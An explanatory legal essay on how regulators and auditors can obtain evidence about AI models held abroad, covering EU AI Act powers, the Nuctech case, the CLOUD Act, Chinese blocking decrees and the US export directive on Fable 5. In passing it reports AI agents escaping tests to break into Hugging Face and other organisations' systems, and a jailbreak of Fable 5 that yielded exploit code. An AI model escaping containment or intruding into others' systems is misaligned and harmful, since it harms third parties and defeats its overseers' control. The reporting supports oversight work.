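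Under Article 101, a provider that ignores an information request, answers it misleadingly or refuses access to the model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount therefore matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a 7% maximum, which applies to other breaches of the Act.

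Interviews are a weaker part of these powers. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations, but Articles 91 and 92 do not mention interviews. The Commission would also struggle to punish an engineer in Singapore who declined to talk. Fortune also reports that the Commission has launched a tool for whistleblowers. This could be a useful source of foreign evidence, because employees can send documents to Brussels without the Commission having to compel anyone. BCCI's fraud came out partly through an informant. However, EU law may not protect a whistleblower in Singapore or Abu Dhabi from dismissal.

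### What the Commission may ask to see

Article 92 leaves the details of access to a separate regulation. The European Commission set them out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

When the Commission requests access, its decision must specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. Access may include:

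- use of the model through an API;
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define;
- the source code;
- the model weights;
- the infrastructure used for hosting the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using it.

The Commission may request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the list of what it may request is not exhaustive. The provider may not impose technical limits that would materially hinder the evaluation. But the access must suit the purpose. An evaluator testing whether the model can help with a cyberattack may need only an API with the safety filters switched off. An evaluator checking whether two checkpoints came from the same training run would need the weights.

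The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the evaluators' questions in the logs and train the model to do well on them. But disabling the logs also makes it harder for the provider to notice a thief who has stolen an evaluator's password and is copying the weights.

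Independent experts must have adequate security arrangements, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto under the regulation.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it has made an initial finding that the provider appears to have broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

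The Commission has five years from an offence to impose a fine. A request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to ten years in total. This helps when evidence is held abroad, because it can take years to arrive, especially if the parent company has to sue its landlord for the records.

In the invented group, the parent could argue that the Commission has no right of access to the Emirati cluster because it is not infrastructure "used for hosting" the model. The cluster did the main training, but it may no longer hold a copy of the model or serve any customers. The Commission could reply that its list only gives examples. It might find it easier to demand the training logs under Article 91, which does not have the "hosting" wording.

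### Whether officials may enter a data centre

Neither Article 92 nor Regulation 2026/1755 gives Commission officials a right to enter a building. Article 92 provides for access to a model by technical means, and an implementing regulation can fill in the details of that power but cannot add a new one. This weakens the argument that employee-level access includes physical entry because some of a provider's employees can enter its data centres. EU laws that do allow officials to enter premises state that power explicitly.

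The AI Act treats finished AI systems, such as chatbots, separately from the models inside them. Article 75, as adopted in 2024, gave the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over systems whose provider also developed the model. EU product law lets those authorities enter business premises, which could help with an office in Paris but would not authorise a visit to one in Abu Dhabi.

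The Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR), which allows the Commission to investigate whether money from non-EU governments distorts competition in Europe, has a rule for such visits. Article 14 lets officials inspect premises inside the Union, and Article 15 lets them inspect in a non-EU country if the Commission has officially notified its government and the government has not objected. This respects the principle that a state needs consent to act on foreign territory, and gives the Commission a recognised procedure for seeking that consent. The AI Act has no equivalent. The parent could still invite Commission officials to the Emirati data centre, and the UAE could agree, but Article 101 of the Act sets no fine for failing to invite them.

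The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers technology suppliers to banks and other financial firms, goes further than either law. European supervisors may inspect a critical supplier's premises outside the EU if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object. Financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated critical. An AI developer needs only a representative, who may have none of the developer's staff, computers or money for a regulator to reach.

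### The first requests and the dispute over testing

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first information requests in late August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

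Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission would not name the companies it had questioned or their countries. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some were Chinese. The Commission has therefore already used Article 2 to question developers far from Europe, although it has not published their answers.

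Two incidents made the security questions urgent. In July an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the agent got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that stores copies of software packages (a package-caching proxy), and that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

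An official told Reuters that both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating them. Constantin (2026), citing the same report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

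The legal dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers consulted by Euronews therefore think the Act does not cover the incidents. A Commission official replied that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

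The wording favours the lawyers' reading, because the exclusion depends on when the testing takes place and does not mention its effects. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The Commission's stronger argument is that a developer with a powerful model already on sale must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

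The answer matters for any group that trains models in one country and sells them in another. The Singapore affiliate runs all its experiments before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could still ask how much computing went into the model on sale, because the provider must document that. But it could have difficulty investigating a dangerous experiment on a model that the group never sold.

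In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Even if a regulator can fine a developer for hiding records, it cannot obtain records that the developer never made.

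By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Nuctech and the power of a local office

A regulator can do more when a foreign group has an office in its territory, because it can send officials with the power to search that office. In the most important recent case, the European Commission sent officials unannounced in April 2024 to the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. This was its first unannounced inspection under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR). It wanted to know whether the two subsidiaries had benefited from foreign subsidies that distorted the EU market.

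The officials asked for data on servers in China, including employees' emails. Nuctech refused, saying that China's data security law and other rules forbade handing it over, according to China Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The two subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it until the court had ruled.

The court's president refused the suspension in August 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission’s Extensive “Dawn Raid” Powers* (2024) interprets the order as confirming that the Commission can inspect the EU premises of a company incorporated elsewhere, and that the company must give it access even to information on servers outside the EU. The subsidiaries could in principle argue that foreign law exposed them to criminal penalties, but a legal commentary published by NYU says they had not shown that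 their staff were unable to reach the data in China. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* concludes that companies in this position may have to seek exemptions from the Chinese authorities or risk penalties from both China and the EU.

In March 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Nuctech's appeal against the refusal to suspend the inspection. Both decisions concerned only whether the inspection should stop while the case continued. A judge who refuses a suspension has found the company's case not strong or urgent enough for emergency relief. The full court can still find that the Commission exceeded its powers.

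The main case, which concerns Nuctech, has moved slowly and was still pending in June 2026. Global Trade Alert's *EU* (2026) records that the Commission published a notice of an in-depth investigation into the company in January 2026. VBB, a law firm that took part, reports in *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that the General Court heard the challenge to the inspections on April 14. A month later, China ordered everyone under its jurisdiction not to assist the EU's measures, which made any voluntary settlement harder.

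According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*, the subsidiaries' main argument is that Article 14 does not allow the Commission to make an EU subsidiary fetch data from the servers of a group company outside the EU. If the court accepts this, a group could protect its records by storing them with a parent outside the EU. The Commission's position rests on EU competition law, which treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking, or business. On that view, which company in the group holds the files matters less than whether the people in the inspected office can open them.

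If a corporate group cuts off its European staff from its parent company's servers before an investigation begins, the staff can truthfully tell an inspector that they have no access. Inspectors should therefore record on the first day which systems local employees can log in to, and ask when and why the group last changed those employees' permissions.

Inspecting a company's office does not guarantee that officials will get the documents they need. The European Commission inspected an Irish office of Temu, the Chinese-owned online shop, in December 2025. Sorainen (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission made a formal but preliminary accusation that Temu and its parent had failed to hand over information about their management, IT systems and business records.

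British courts have taken a narrower view of demands on foreign parents. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud, was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company. When an executive of the parent came to London for a meeting, officials handed her a notice demanding documents from the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the law behind the notice did not apply to a foreign company with no presence in Britain. Parliament could have given the office a wider power but had not. Whether an examiner can use a local subsidiary to demand evidence from its foreign parent therefore depends on the wording of each law.

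The invented group has no EU office for the Commission to inspect. If it opened one in Dublin and gave the staff there access to the parent's training logs, the Commission could try to obtain those logs in an FSR or competition case. Cheap electricity from an Emirati state company might count as a foreign subsidy. But the Commission would need grounds to suspect a market distortion, and could not use an inspection as a pretext for checking the model's safety.

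### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

Under American law, whether someone must hand over a record often depends on whether they control it, wherever it is stored. The case that tested this for cloud storage began in December 2013, when a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but not the emails, which were on a server in Dublin.

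The government argued that the server's location was irrelevant because Microsoft could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. Microsoft answered that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the basis for the warrant, did not apply to data abroad, and that the government should ask Ireland for help. A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress changed the law the following month and the Court declared the case moot.

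The CLOUD Act requires providers of electronic communications and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is stored outside the United States. It did not change the rules on when officials may demand the data. To obtain the contents of an account, they generally need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause of a crime.

For an AI audit, the CLOUD Act is narrower than its reputation suggests:

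- It covers what a service provider stores for its customers. If the Emirati subsidiary keeps the weights on its own servers, no outside provider holds them. If it keeps a backup with an American cloud company, a warrant to that company could reach the backup even in Abu Dhabi.
- It serves law enforcement. A private auditor cannot use it, and neither can a regulator that only wants a routine count of training runs.
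- A provider can ask a court to cancel or change a demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. For other countries, a provider must rely on older and less predictable rules about conflicts between laws.
- It gives nobody a right to enter a foreign building or count chips.

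Prosecutors can also use grand jury subpoenas, an older tool that isn't limited to cloud companies. In the early 1980s, a federal grand jury in Florida subpoenaed the Bank of Nova Scotia's Miami office for records in the Cayman Islands. The bank argued that Cayman secrecy law prevented it from complying. The courts fined it $25,000 for each day of delay, a total of $1.825 million.

The Californian parent could receive a similar subpoena for its subsidiary's records in the Emirates, since it owns the subsidiary and can order it to produce them. The Singapore affiliate would be a harder case if the parent held only 45% of its shares. A court would ask whether the parent had a contractual right to the records or could get them in practice. A clause that gives the parent copies of all training logs would largely settle the question, and an examiner can look for one when compiling the inventory.

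### American audit laws and bills

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require them to hire an outside auditor. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check the claims. They also say California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system, which suggests the state can't yet do much of the checking.

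SB 53's revenue test counts foreign affiliates because its definition of an affiliate has no geographical limit, but the law does not require those affiliates to open their records. California would have to demand the records from the parent company. SB 53 also has no equivalent of Article 92 of the EU AI Act that would let the state request a model's weights.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar structure but a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. A developer could miss this deadline in good faith if its foreign affiliate took a week to tell the parent what had happened. A New York examiner would therefore want to see the affiliate's own incident log, showing when its staff first noticed the problem. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar state law.

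Two California bills from 2025 would have set rules for AI auditors and certifiers. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill, in its original form, gave auditors a right to evidence from foreign affiliates. Under SB 813, though, a certifying body could have required such access for certification, and a developer that wanted the legal protection would have had to arrange it.

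The FRONTIER Act is a federal proposal, and an examiner cannot rely on it unless Congress passes it. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 commits them to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor appointed under the accord would see a foreign affiliate's records only if the company's contract with the auditor allowed it.

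### Contracts and licences

A contract can give an auditor broader access than most of these laws do. It can name every company in the group and grant access to buildings, logs, weights and staff. It can also work in countries where a foreign regulator has no power. The experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 are less free to travel than a private auditor, because they act on the Commission's behalf and the UAE could treat their visit as an official act.

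A contract binds only those who signed it, so if only the parent signs, the Singapore landlord owes the auditor nothing. The parent would have to promise access to its affiliates' records, and each affiliate would have to put matching terms into its own leases and cloud contracts.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires a bank that depends on an outside technology company for a critical function to have a contract that lets the bank, its auditors and its regulator inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents. The supplier agrees because it would otherwise lose the bank's business. An AI law could impose the same duty on developers that rent chips, and the company in Singapore that rents out the chips would then have to accept an audit clause or lose the customer.

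The clause should identify the racks the affiliate rents by serial number, because a landlord with other customers will reasonably insist that the auditor see only those racks. It should also cover the landlord's power readings and access records for them, because the affiliate did not write these and can't easily alter them. The duty to keep records should continue after the lease ends. Otherwise the affiliate could finish a training run, return the chips and leave the auditor with nothing to inspect.

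An export licence works in a similar way, because BIS can require reporting or inspections as a condition of receiving chips. A company that wants its next shipment has a strong reason to comply, and a host government that wants the data centre has a reason to consent. The licence gives BIS some authority over the Emirati subsidiary's 10,000 chips for as long as they remain subject to American export rules, though this may not extend to the model weights produced on them. It gives the EU no authority over the chips or the weights.

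Timing limits both methods. The parent can add an audit clause cheaply while negotiating a lease, because the landlord wants the business. If the Singapore affiliate has already signed a three-year lease, the landlord can refuse to reopen it or charge for doing so, and the training logs may be gone by the time the lease is due for renewal.

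## When foreign law forbids disclosure

One state may order a company to disclose evidence that another state's law forbids it to release. Suppose the hypothetical group's research affiliate were in Shanghai instead of Singapore. The European Commission could fine the Californian parent for withholding the affiliate's training logs, and Chinese authorities could fine the affiliate for sending them.

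Companies have an incentive to exaggerate conflicts between foreign law and an audit request. An examiner should therefore ask for a written objection that cites the article of law, lists the records it covers, names the authority that could permit disclosure, and gives the date the company applied for permission. The examiner should then look for another copy of the records, since some of these laws apply only to data stored in the country, and the parent company may already have the same logs in California. A narrower request may also help, because the dates, chips and FLOPs of one training run are easier to release than a server that also holds employees' emails.

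### What the main laws forbid

Some of these laws apply because a foreign authority wants the data. Others depend on what the data contains or who would see it.

| Law | What it protects | What triggers it | Lawful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in China | Disclosure to a foreign court or law-enforcement body | Approval by the Chinese authorities |
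| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal information stored in China | The same | The same |
| China's state-secrets rules | Information classed as secret | Disclosure to anyone without clearance | Approval by the secrecy authorities |
| France's blocking statute | Economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information | Collecting it as evidence for foreign proceedings | A treaty procedure |
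| GDPR, Article 48 | Personal data under EU law | A foreign order that demands the data | A treaty, or another ground in the GDPR |
| US export controls | Controlled technology and software | Sending it abroad, or releasing certain kinds to a foreign national in the United States | A licence from BIS |

Article 36 is broad because the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information. For a serious breach, the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and revoke its business licence. The company could argue that it may show its logs to a private auditor, because the auditor is not a foreign authority. That argument weakens if the auditor's contract allows the auditor to pass the logs to the AI Office.

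The state-secrets rules apply to private auditors too. The rules cover science and technology as well as defence, and a company may not know that a record is secret until it asks. Anyone who illegally supplies state secrets to a foreign organisation can go to prison, so a company's lawyers will tend to withhold any record that might be secret.

France passed its blocking statute in 1968 and widened it in 1980. Even asking for evidence outside the treaty channels is an offence, punishable by up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000 for an individual. In the only well-known conviction, the French courts fined a lawyer €10,000 in 2007. Since 2022, companies that receive a foreign request have had to report it to a government office for economic security, which has a month to give its opinion on whether the statute applies.

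Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts disclosure to foreign authorities less than companies sometimes suggest. If California demanded logs containing prompts from the hospital in Lyon, the demand alone would not justify the transfer. But the company could still send the logs if another part of the GDPR allowed it, or if it removed the personal data first. Removing names may not be enough, because a doctor's prompt can identify a patient by describing an unusual illness.

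### China's orders against foreign investigations

In April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations, known as Decree 835, against what it considers improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains that the Ministry of Justice leads the assessment of foreign measures. The ministry may consider international law, the foreign state's connection with the matter, and harm to China or to Chinese companies. It can then forbid anyone to carry out or assist with a measure. Chinese companies and individuals may ask the ministry for an exception.

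The decree goes further than Article 36, which concerns the release of data. A ban on assistance could also stop an engineer from giving an interview or running a test for a foreign regulator. The Chinese government can place foreigners who take part in a banned measure on a list of "malicious entities", freeze their assets in China and restrict data exports to them. According to White & Case, the penalties can extend to companies that a listed organisation controls. An audit firm that helped the Commission from its Brussels office could therefore put its Beijing office at risk. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* points out that the decree leaves important terms undefined and has no detailed guidelines, which makes the risk hard to measure.

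The ministry first used the decree on May 15, against the Commission's investigation of Nuctech, the scanner maker that had refused to hand over data from its Chinese servers. The ministry found that the EU had compelled Chinese financial institutions to provide non-essential internal data stored in China (China Justice Observer, 2026). AI auditors use banks, landlords and suppliers to check what a company tells them, and such an order can stop these third parties, as well as the company, from sharing information.

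The second order came on August 19 and concerned JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. The Commission was investigating the company's $2.5 billion bid for the German electronics chain Ceconomy over possible foreign subsidies. Reuters' *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe* reports that the ministry told organisations not to implement or assist with the investigation. A day later, Reuters reported, citing an EU filing, that JD.com had offered remedies. The company may have made the offer before the order or obtained an exception. Either way, such an order does not necessarily end a company's dealings with the regulator.

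Both cases were about subsidies, but the decree is not limited to subsidies. The Commission has reportedly sent information requests under the AI Act to Chinese developers, and the ministry could respond the same way to those.

A companion regulation, Decree 834, affects the tracing of chips through their suppliers. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* explains that Article 13 of the decree covers the collection of supply-chain information in China, including through audits, questionnaires and site visits. Article 13 does not ban legitimate audits, but an auditor who breaks existing Chinese data or security law during one faces a greater risk of enforcement.

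### The American directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign access to a model within hours. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

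Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could produce the same results.

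On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains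 that the Commerce Department does not publish these "is-informed" letters and had regularly used them to restrict chip sales to China. The department had not previously applied one to every foreigner in the world.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking internet addresses by country would not have worked, because the order applied to a Canadian in Chicago but not to an American in Toronto. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

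On June 26 the Commerce Department issued a second letter removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 still required a licence. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 became available again only to a set of approved American organisations.

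By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government expanded access to some future models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). In July the head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

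### Whether remote access is an export

Lawyers doubt that export law gives the Commerce Department this much power over API access, since users never receive the weights. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access and would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

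The "deemed export" rule raises a further difficulty. It treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. But according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rule doesn't cover compiled programs.

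Rozenshtein offers a theory more favourable to the government, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained the information needed to build, for example, a cyber weapon. This might justify controls on dangerous outputs, but the letter named the models and identified no such outputs. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

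The government has a much stronger case when an examiner asks for model weights. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and many lawyers describe it as rescinded, but National Law Review found in July 2026 that the rule was still in the regulations and that BIS could resume enforcement without notice. The rule also covers weights that companies train abroad in facilities built around American chips. The invented group's declared total is just below 10^26 operations. If an audit pushed the total over that threshold, the weights could need an American licence to leave the UAE, which would make it harder for the Commission to get them.

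### What the directive means for regulators and evaluators

The directive predated the Commission's AI Act powers, which began in August, so the two never clashed. If a similar order arrived during an Article 92 evaluation, the provider would have to choose between a European fine and an American export violation, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. It would almost certainly obey the American order. The legal doubts would do little to help the Commission right away, because Anthropic complied within hours and the lawsuit had produced no relief by the time the department lifted the controls.

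Foreign testers on good terms with the developer would also lose access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names Britain's AI Security Institute among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Under the June 12 letter, Anthropic could not have let the institute's British staff continue without a licence. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says companies are already reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. An export order would give companies a lawful reason to refuse.

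American evaluators have the same problem if they employ foreigners. A private laboratory in San Francisco might have a British biologist, an Indian programmer and an American manager working on one test. Only the manager could have continued under the June 12 letter, unless the others were permanent residents. The June 26 exemption covered foreign employees only if their employer was on the government's list, so an unlisted laboratory would still have needed a licence for them.

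Foreign staff can create an export problem even when the government does not restrict export of the model itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that a test for chemical, biological or cyber capabilities could release controlled information to whoever runs it. For example, if the model correctly answers a question about making a nerve agent, the tester learns that information. The article recommends a published system for vetting foreign staff according to how sensitive their access is.

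Evaluators can prepare by recording the citizenship and permanent residence status of everyone involved, including contractors who only read the outputs. They can also keep a small team of US citizens and permanent residents who could finish a test if the government restricted access. Such a team would preserve some evidence but might lack the specialist who could tell whether an answer was dangerous.

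### How courts weigh the conflict

American courts have the most developed test for these conflicts, which comes from the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court*. Two people injured when a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa sued the manufacturers, which the French state owned. The companies argued that the French blocking statute prevented them from supplying documents and that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention.

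The Court ruled that the convention was optional and that a blocking statute did not remove an American court's power to order disclosure. But judges should first consider the other country's interests, and the Court listed five relevant factors. Suppose California's attorney general sued the parent under SB 53 and wanted the logs of the affiliate's discarded experiments, which in this version are in Shanghai. A court might apply the factors like this:

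- **Importance of the evidence.** The group declared 0.4×10^25 FLOP less than the threshold, so these experiments could determine whether the law applied. This favours disclosure.
- **Precision of the request.** A request for the job logs of named experiments is stronger than one for all the affiliate's records.
- **Origin of the information.** The affiliate wrote the logs in China, which favours the company.
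- **Other sources.** If the parent has monthly summaries in California, the court may want the state to try those first.
- **National interests.** The court would compare the American interest in enforcing the law with China's interest in controlling the data.

Many courts also consider the hardship to the company and whether it acted in good faith. In *Aérospatiale*, four justices wanted courts to try the convention first in most cases, partly because judges tend to favour their own country's interests. The weak French penalties have also made it easier for American courts to order disclosure. A Chinese order that names a particular investigation would be harder to dismiss as an empty threat.

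Courts may also decide that the foreign law does not forbid disclosure. In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), an American software company accused a Chinese engineering firm of using pirated programs. The firm said that China's Personal Information Protection Law barred it from sending its computers to the United States without its employees' consent. The judge disagreed because the law has an exception for legal duties, which he read to include duties under American law. A Chinese authority might read the exception differently, and its reading would apply to the employees who shipped the computers.

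Courts decide whether to order disclosure separately from whether to punish a company that fails to comply. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not have dismissed the case of a company that had tried in good faith to produce records but was prevented by Swiss law. A company that applied promptly for permission to disclose and offered alternatives is therefore in a better position than one that only cited the foreign law. But good faith may not be enough. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation into North Korean sanctions violations.

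The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 lets a court seek evidence abroad without forcing the company to break either country's law. The court sends a letter of request to a central authority in the other country, which passes it to a local court to gather the evidence. The receiving state can refuse if it believes the request threatens its sovereignty or security. China also allows pretrial requests only for documents that the letter clearly lists and that closely concern the case. The process can take more than a year.

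The convention would be of little use in most AI audits. It covers requests by courts in civil or commercial matters, so neither the AI Office nor BIS can use it to gather evidence for its own investigation. A private auditor has no court to make the request unless someone sues.

### Lawful ways through

An examiner who cannot get the original records may still have several lawful options. Each provides less evidence than the originals would and gives someone a chance to abuse the arrangement.

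| Way through | Evidence lost | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or an export licence | Records outside the permit, and any that disappear during the wait | The state, by releasing only harmless records, or the company, by applying late |
| Redaction | The deleted passages and the context they gave | The company, by labelling bad findings as secrets |
| Review inside the country | Copies that a second examiner could recheck | Local officials, by watching what the examiner reads |
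| Locally cleared staff | The examiner's own view of the records | The staff's government, by putting pressure on them |
| Tests that release only results | Problems that the test was not designed to find | The company, by running the test on false records |
| An agreement between governments | Anything outside its terms | Either government, by suspending it during another dispute |

Seeking permission is the best option when there is time, because the examiner may then get the actual records. The company normally applies, but the examiner should help write the application, since a badly described request is easy to refuse. Meanwhile, the company can lodge hashes of the files with a local notary. If permission comes six months later, the examiner can use the hashes to check whether anyone has altered the files since, though not whether the files were accurate to begin with.

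If a company redacts its engineers' names from a log, the examiner can still see the chips, dates and FLOPs of each job. But under Casper and colleagues' principles, which count discarded experiments, the examiner also needs to know what each job was for, and the company may redact that as a trade secret or a state secret. The examiner should require a numbered list of deletions with the legal reason for each. A local lawyer whom the company does not pay can then check a sample against the originals.

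An examiner who reviews the records inside the country can see the originals without sending copies abroad. American inspectors of Chinese audit firms have used a version of this approach in Hong Kong, under an agreement between the two governments. Any such arrangement has to cover the examiner's notes, because exporting figures copied by hand from a secret document may be as illegal as exporting the document. It also needs to protect local employees. In 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and detained five of its Chinese staff.

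Locally cleared staff can see material that a foreign examiner cannot, but the local government may also see what they find. Under China's new measures on data-security risk assessments, for example, companies with important data must have it assessed at least once a year and may use an outside institution, according to National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026). The cyberspace regulator shares the reports with telecommunications, police and state security authorities. A foreign regulator might learn something from such a report, but employees who know where it goes may be less frank with the assessors. In the United States, a foreign regulator could hire American citizens to test a restricted model, but would still need advice on whether their report contained controlled information.

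An examiner can answer narrow questions with a test that releases only its results. To check the affiliate's declared 0.6×10^25 FLOP, the examiner writes a program that adds up the computation recorded in the affiliate's job logs. A local official inspects the program and confirms that it cannot copy anything except the total. The program runs in Shanghai, and only the total is sent abroad. The examiner also needs evidence that the logs are complete, such as power readings from the landlord, because a total computed from false records would be wrong. Article 36 may still apply, since a total is also a record of information, so the company should get approval before sending it to a foreign authority. If the Ministry of Justice had issued an order under Decree 835, running the program could count as assistance.

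Governments could settle many of these problems in advance by agreeing what examiners may see and where. Decree 835 provides for treaties, diplomacy or consultation between authorities when China and another state both claim jurisdiction. Such agreements take years to negotiate, and the existing ones, which deal with criminal evidence and financial audits, do not cover model weights or training logs.

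Which option is good enough depends on the question. A total from a program in Shanghai might show whether the group crossed California's threshold, but to learn whether the parent directed the affiliate's work, an examiner would need contracts, emails and interviews with the people who gave the instructions.

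## Testing a model held in another country

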